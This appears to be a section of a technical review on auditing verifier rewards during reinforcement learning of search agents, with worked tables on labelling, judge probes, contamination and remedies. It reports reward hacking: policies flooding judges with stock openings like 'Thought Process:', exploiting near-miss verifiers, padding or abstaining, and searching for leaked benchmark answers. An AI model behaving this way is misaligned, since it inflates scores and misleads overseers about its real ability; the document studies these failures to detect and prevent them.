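Zhu and Kang's experiment with the model's own mistakes is the nearest test of a shared error, and the loss of 8.5 to 10 points shows that such errors can do real harm. But the experiment's labels came from the policy, and all of them were wrong. None of the studies above ran a closer test, which would plant one false page in a corpus, give the policy access to that corpus, and compare a verifier that searches it with one that searches a clean copy.

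A different judge doesn't help if it reads the same page, since an accurate reader will also conclude that Adams was mayor. A separate corpus helps more, but only to the extent that its errors are independent. If 10% of questions have a false page in the policy's corpus and 10% have one in the verifier's, independent errors would coincide on at most 1% of questions. If the verifier's pages were copied from the policy's, the errors would coincide on nearly all of the affected 10%.

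## Auditing the reward before and during training

When the policy and the verifier share an error, the reward rises and nothing in the training log looks wrong. Finding such an error requires a check that relies on neither the reference answers nor the training corpus. The easiest such check is to have a person label some rollouts before training starts.

### Labelling a sample

The auditor runs the policy, separates the rewarded rollouts from the unrewarded ones and draws a random sample from each group, which ensures enough of both even if rewards are rare. The labeller sees the question and the final answer, but not the reward or the reference answer, and looks up the fact in a source that training did not use. For the mayor question, that source is the council minutes. A labeller who consulted the local history would wrongly mark "Adams" as right.

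Suppose the verifier rewarded 400 of 1,000 rollouts. The auditor checks 100 of the rewarded ones and finds 8 wrong, then checks 100 of the other 600 and finds 15 right. Scaling both samples up gives these estimates:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| Not rewarded | 90 | 510 | 600 |
| Total | 458 | 542 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (the share of right answers that the verifier rewards) and the false-positive rate are therefore

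$$\frac{368}{458} \approx 0.80, \qquad \frac{32}{542} \approx 0.06, \qquad J \approx 0.74$$

The 8% from the first sample is the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, not the false-positive rate. The table also shows that the policy's accuracy is about 46%, although its average reward is 40%.

Samples of 100 leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% interval is about 4% to 15% for 8 wrong answers in 100, and about 9% to 23% for 15 right answers in 100. Together, these intervals imply a J between roughly 0.65 and 0.84. About three-quarters of the variance in J comes from the unrewarded sample, so extra labels help most there.

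These intervals assume that each rollout comes from a different question. Rollouts for the same question share a reference answer, so the reward's errors on them tend to occur together. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight rollouts, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 100 labels from whole groups would give about as much information as 21 independent labels.

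A good average can also hide a type of question on which the reward works backwards. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 rollouts answer questions about who holds an office now, and many of the reference answers are out of date. The following split fits the same totals:

| Question type | Rewarded, right | Rewarded, wrong | Unrewarded, right | Unrewarded, wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current office-holders | 22 | 28 | 35 | 15 | −0.27 |
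| Everything else | 346 | 4 | 55 | 495 | 0.85 |

On questions about current office-holders, the verifier rewards wrong answers more often than right ones, so the average update favours outdated names. A random sample of 100 rewarded rollouts would include only about 12 of these questions. Labelling 30 rewarded rollouts of each question type would make the problem obvious, since about 17 of the 30 for this type would be wrong. Questions with numerical answers and questions whose reference answers came from a single website are also worth sampling separately.

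### Finding bad questions and weak judges early

Checking every question by hand is impractical, but a quick first pass can show which ones to check. Zhang tested this on code by sampling 16 programs per task from the model before training and flagging those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. Tasks with more flagged programs also tended to reward more wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.

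For factual questions, the auditor could score 16 answers per question with both the training verifier and a slower one that searches more widely, then have people check the questions on which the two disagree most. This method has not yet been shown to work outside code, and it finds only mistakes that the untrained policy makes. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a verifier that accepted near misses had a false-positive rate of almost 1 by about step 50, because the policy had learned to produce near misses. The auditor should therefore label new samples during and after training.

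A judge also needs to be tested on answers chosen to fool it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, single symbols and stock openings such as "Thought Process:" led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

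A useful set of probes includes an empty answer, a stock opening, a list of candidates and a sentence that denies the right answer. It should also include correct answers in unusual forms, to measure false negatives. In an audit of mathematics checkers, four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, all mathematically identical to the reference answer. A set of a few hundred probes is small enough to rerun whenever the judge, its prompt or the answer extraction changes.

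### Testing whether answers depend on the source

Labels show whether the reward is right, but not whether the policy used the source to earn it. Four changes to the evidence help test whether it did, and they work best on questions whose supporting documents are known.

| Change | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off retrieval | Accuracy barely falls | The policy answers from memory, so the reward teaches little about searching |
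| Remove the key document | The answer stays right | The policy remembers the fact or found it on another page |
| Remove the key document | The answer becomes wrong | The policy needed the document but guessed without it |
| Remove the key document | The policy abstains | The policy needed the document and noticed that it was missing |
| Alter the fact in the document | The answer changes to match | The policy relies on the page |
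| Alter the fact in the document | The answer stays the same | The policy relies on memory or another page, or never found this one |
| Use a newer snapshot | Only answers to changed facts change | The policy follows the current source |
| Use a newer snapshot | Old answers remain | The policy relies on memory or prefers old pages |

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applied the first two changes to recent search agents. Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5%. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, let models answer once without retrieval and found that GPT-5.5 was right on up to 28% of the questions, while open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. Because the share of questions answered without retrieval depends heavily on the model and the number of attempts, a designer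 should measure it on the policy being trained instead of relying on a published figure.

The six models averaged 26.1% without search, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection that lacked the supporting documents. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and do worse when nothing confirms it. More than half of their queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, which fits this conclusion. When a search found supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

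But some of the fall in the score could be good behaviour. A policy that has to answer from documents should drop a remembered answer that the documents don't support, and the score counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer. An auditor who repeats the test should count abstentions and wrong answers separately.

The auditor would alter the fact in the mayor question by replacing "Thomas Baker" with an invented name in every passage that names him as mayor. The altered passages can also test a judge that is supposed to check evidence. If the judge still marks "Baker" as supported when the altered minutes name someone else, it's relying on its memory.

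When using a newer snapshot, the auditor should score questions about changed and unchanged facts separately. If accuracy falls on both, the new search index is probably the cause, since questions about unchanged facts still have the same answers.

*LiveBrowseComp* tests up-to-date search more directly. Its 335 questions depend on facts that were less than 90 days old when it was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. The drop may be smaller for some models. In a comparison by Pang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.2% on BrowseComp and 51.0% on LiveBrowseComp, but these scores came from published reports whose test conditions may differ.

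### Looking for leaked answers

A policy that searches the open web may find the dataset and its answers. It can then earn a full reward by copying them, and checking whether its answers depend on retrieval would not reveal this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured such leaks on six medical benchmarks. They distinguished search results whose URLs pointed to a dataset or exam site, pages that contained the question's text, and pages that also gave the answer. They used a judge to identify the last type, and on one benchmark it found 83.3% of the cases people had identified, with no false alarms.

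One study of Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, reported that it retrieved a page that leaked the answer for 24% of the questions from MedMCQA, 8% from the medical part of MMLU, and 1 to 3% from the other four benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the agent was right on about 95% of the questions with a leaked answer and 85% of the rest. If the leaked questions were otherwise no easier, the leaks added about 2.4 points to its overall MedMCQA score.

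The paper's estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% has weaker support. It is based on 149 questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark and seems to compare accuracy on all of them (24.8%) with accuracy on those where no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). The agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could raise accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. On two of the six benchmarks, accuracy was lower when a suspicious address appeared, so counting addresses is a poor way to measure the effect of leaks.

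Leakage can be frequent and still have little effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only two points higher with search (99%) than without it (97%).

Pang and colleagues measured the effect on BrowseComp by blocking the leaks. They counted a query or page request as a leak when it targeted a known dataset site and a judge confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. The table gives percentages.

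| Agent | Rollouts with a leak | Accuracy on those, unblocked | Accuracy on those, blocked | Overall, unblocked | Overall, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 | 51.9 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 | 76.2 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 69.6 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 | 46.5 | 63.4 | 58.3 |

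Blocking had a small effect on three agents, but it lowered Agents-A1's score by 5.1 points, from above that of Pang and colleagues' own 9-billion-parameter agent (61.6%) to below it. Pang and colleagues had an interest in this result, but blocking is a more direct test than comparing different sets of questions.

Both studies examined evaluation. A leak could do more harm during training because the update would reinforce the search that found it, most strongly if the other rollouts in the group failed. Neither study tested how quickly a policy learns to look for leaks.

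Searching a local corpus that contains no copies of the dataset avoids leakage. For live search, Pang and colleagues block dataset sites and URLs that contain a benchmark's name, filter queries and search results by the same rules, and restrict access to local files. These rules miss copies on unfamiliar sites, and many exam questions appear on study sites and forums. Comparing the text of retrieved pages with the training question catches more copies. Restricting search to trusted sites may not help if the questions came from those sites. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

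### What to watch during training

The average reward can rise because answers improve or because the model gets better at satisfying the verifier. A few other measurements can distinguish these cases, and most require only a count.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts that give an answer | It falls | The policy avoids answering or abstains on questions it knows |
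| Answer length | It rises on short-answer questions | The policy lists several candidates |
| Searches per question | They fall towards zero | The policy answers from memory |
| Searches per question | They rise without finding new evidence | The policy repeats queries to earn a process reward |
| Citations per answer | They rise faster than supported claims | The policy cites whatever it retrieved |
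| Claims per answer | They fall sharply | The policy writes sparse, safe answers |
| Claims per answer | They rise while relevance falls | The policy pads its answers with easy facts |
| Queries that name a dataset or its host | They rise | The policy looks for leaked answers |
| Gap between the reward and a separate verifier's score | It widens | The policy exploits the training verifier |

Each sign can also have a harmless cause. A policy may search less because its searches have improved, as with GiGPO, the step-credit method that searched least and found the most marked documents. The auditor should therefore read some rollouts before changing the reward. A language model can help read them. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited a biased judge, without being told about the judge.

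The gap in the last row is the most informative measurement. Egashira and colleagues could compare the reward with the true answer at every step because their task was arithmetic. For factual questions, the closest substitute is a verifier kept out of training, with a different model and corpus, whose errors the auditor has measured by hand.

Whether the gap between the reward and the true score is growing matters more than its size. A steady gap may do little harm, as with the lenient tests in Zhang's experiment, but a widening gap suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the verifier. In two of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the reward and the true score diverged only after about 250 and 450 steps, so a pilot run of 100 steps would not have shown the problem.

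In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, he advises examining each part of the reward separately and auditing the policy's behaviour. He also warns against small tests, because a ranking based on 36 samples changed when he used 500. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and about 4 with 500.

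### Choosing a remedy

The best remedy depends on which error the audit finds. The table compares the main options, with gains in percentage points.

| Remedy | Error it fixes | Main cost | Evidence from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop questions without retrievable evidence | Rewards for recall when the search can't succeed | Fewer training questions | Factual questions: recovered 2.4 of the 4.1 points lost |
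| Store several reference answers | Rejected correct answers | Finding and checking the alternatives | Small gain in one test |
| Recheck rejected answers with a model | Rejected correct answers | More computing and new false positives | Mathematics: gains of 2.3 to 2.8 |
| Correct the reference answers | Rewarded false answers | Expert time | Database questions: gains of 5.7 to 12.1 |
| Date the answers and documents | Stale answers | Regular updates | None in the studies covered here |
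| Correct the advantages for noise | Random errors at known rates | Estimating the error rates | Mostly mathematics: gains of 1.2 to 6.7 with real verifiers |

*Dropping questions* needs a clear criterion. Zhao and colleagues removed questions whose marked documents were missing from the corpus. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, reports that DeepResearcher drops any question the untrained model answers correctly at least once in ten attempts. This removes questions the model can answer from memory, but also some it usually gets wrong. A question it answers correctly 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being dropped. As with DeepDive's difficulty filter, the remaining questions are more likely to have wrong reference answers, so those answers need checking afterwards.

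Listing several reference answers and adding a second check both address the 90 correct answers that earned no reward in the worked example. There is little evidence that listing several answers improves training. Gupta and Joshi cite one test in which equivalent answers helped only slightly, and that test used the policy's probability of the reference answer as the reward, rather than a string match.

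The evidence for a second check is better, but it comes only from mathematics. TinyV, a method in the same survey, sends an answer to a 1.5-billion-parameter model only if a rule has rejected it. This raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Another combination of a rule and a model gained 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. TinyV's false-positive rate is unknown.

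In the worked example, suppose a second check of the 600 rejected answers accepts 80% of the 90 correct ones and 5% of the 510 wrong ones. This adds 72 correct answers and about 26 wrong ones to those rewarded. J rises from 0.74 to 0.85, but the share of rewarded answers that are correct falls from 92% to 88%. If the second check accepted more than about 17% of the wrong answers, J would fall below 0.74.

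Researchers disagree about which of these numbers to prioritise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues advise maximising J, while Plesner and colleagues advise keeping rewarded answers correct. If the errors are random, J is the better guide, and this second check would strengthen the training signal. If the 26 wrong answers share a style that the policy can learn, training will produce more like them, so it would be safer to leave some correct answers unrewarded.

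Correcting the reference answers is the only remedy in Gupta and Joshi's survey that worked when the answers were wrong. Corrected answers can become outdated, so each answer needs the period for which it holds, and each document needs a publication date. A program can then find the questions that a new snapshot affects. Questions about a fixed date, such as who was mayor on a particular day, avoid most of this work, but they don't teach the policy to find current facts.

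*Noise correction* leaves the data alone and adjusts the update for the verifier's error rates. If f is the false-positive rate, the simplest version replaces each reward r with

$$r' = \frac{r - f}{J}$$

With the estimates from the worked example, the correction changes a reward of 1 to 1.26 and a reward of 0 to −0.08. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as with a perfect verifier. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels this change exactly, so the published methods apply their corrections after that step. Dividing by J also magnifies chance variation, by a factor of five if J is 0.2.

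Another version needs only the false-negative rate, which the program can estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rule's rejections to a small verifier. This correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the experimenters made the rule reject correct answers in certain formats. With a real rule's errors, the two versions gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. A related method gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models.

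These corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question. They failed when the reference answers were the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates. If the stored answer to the mayor question is "Adams", correcting for an overall J of 0.74 still pushes the policy towards Adams.
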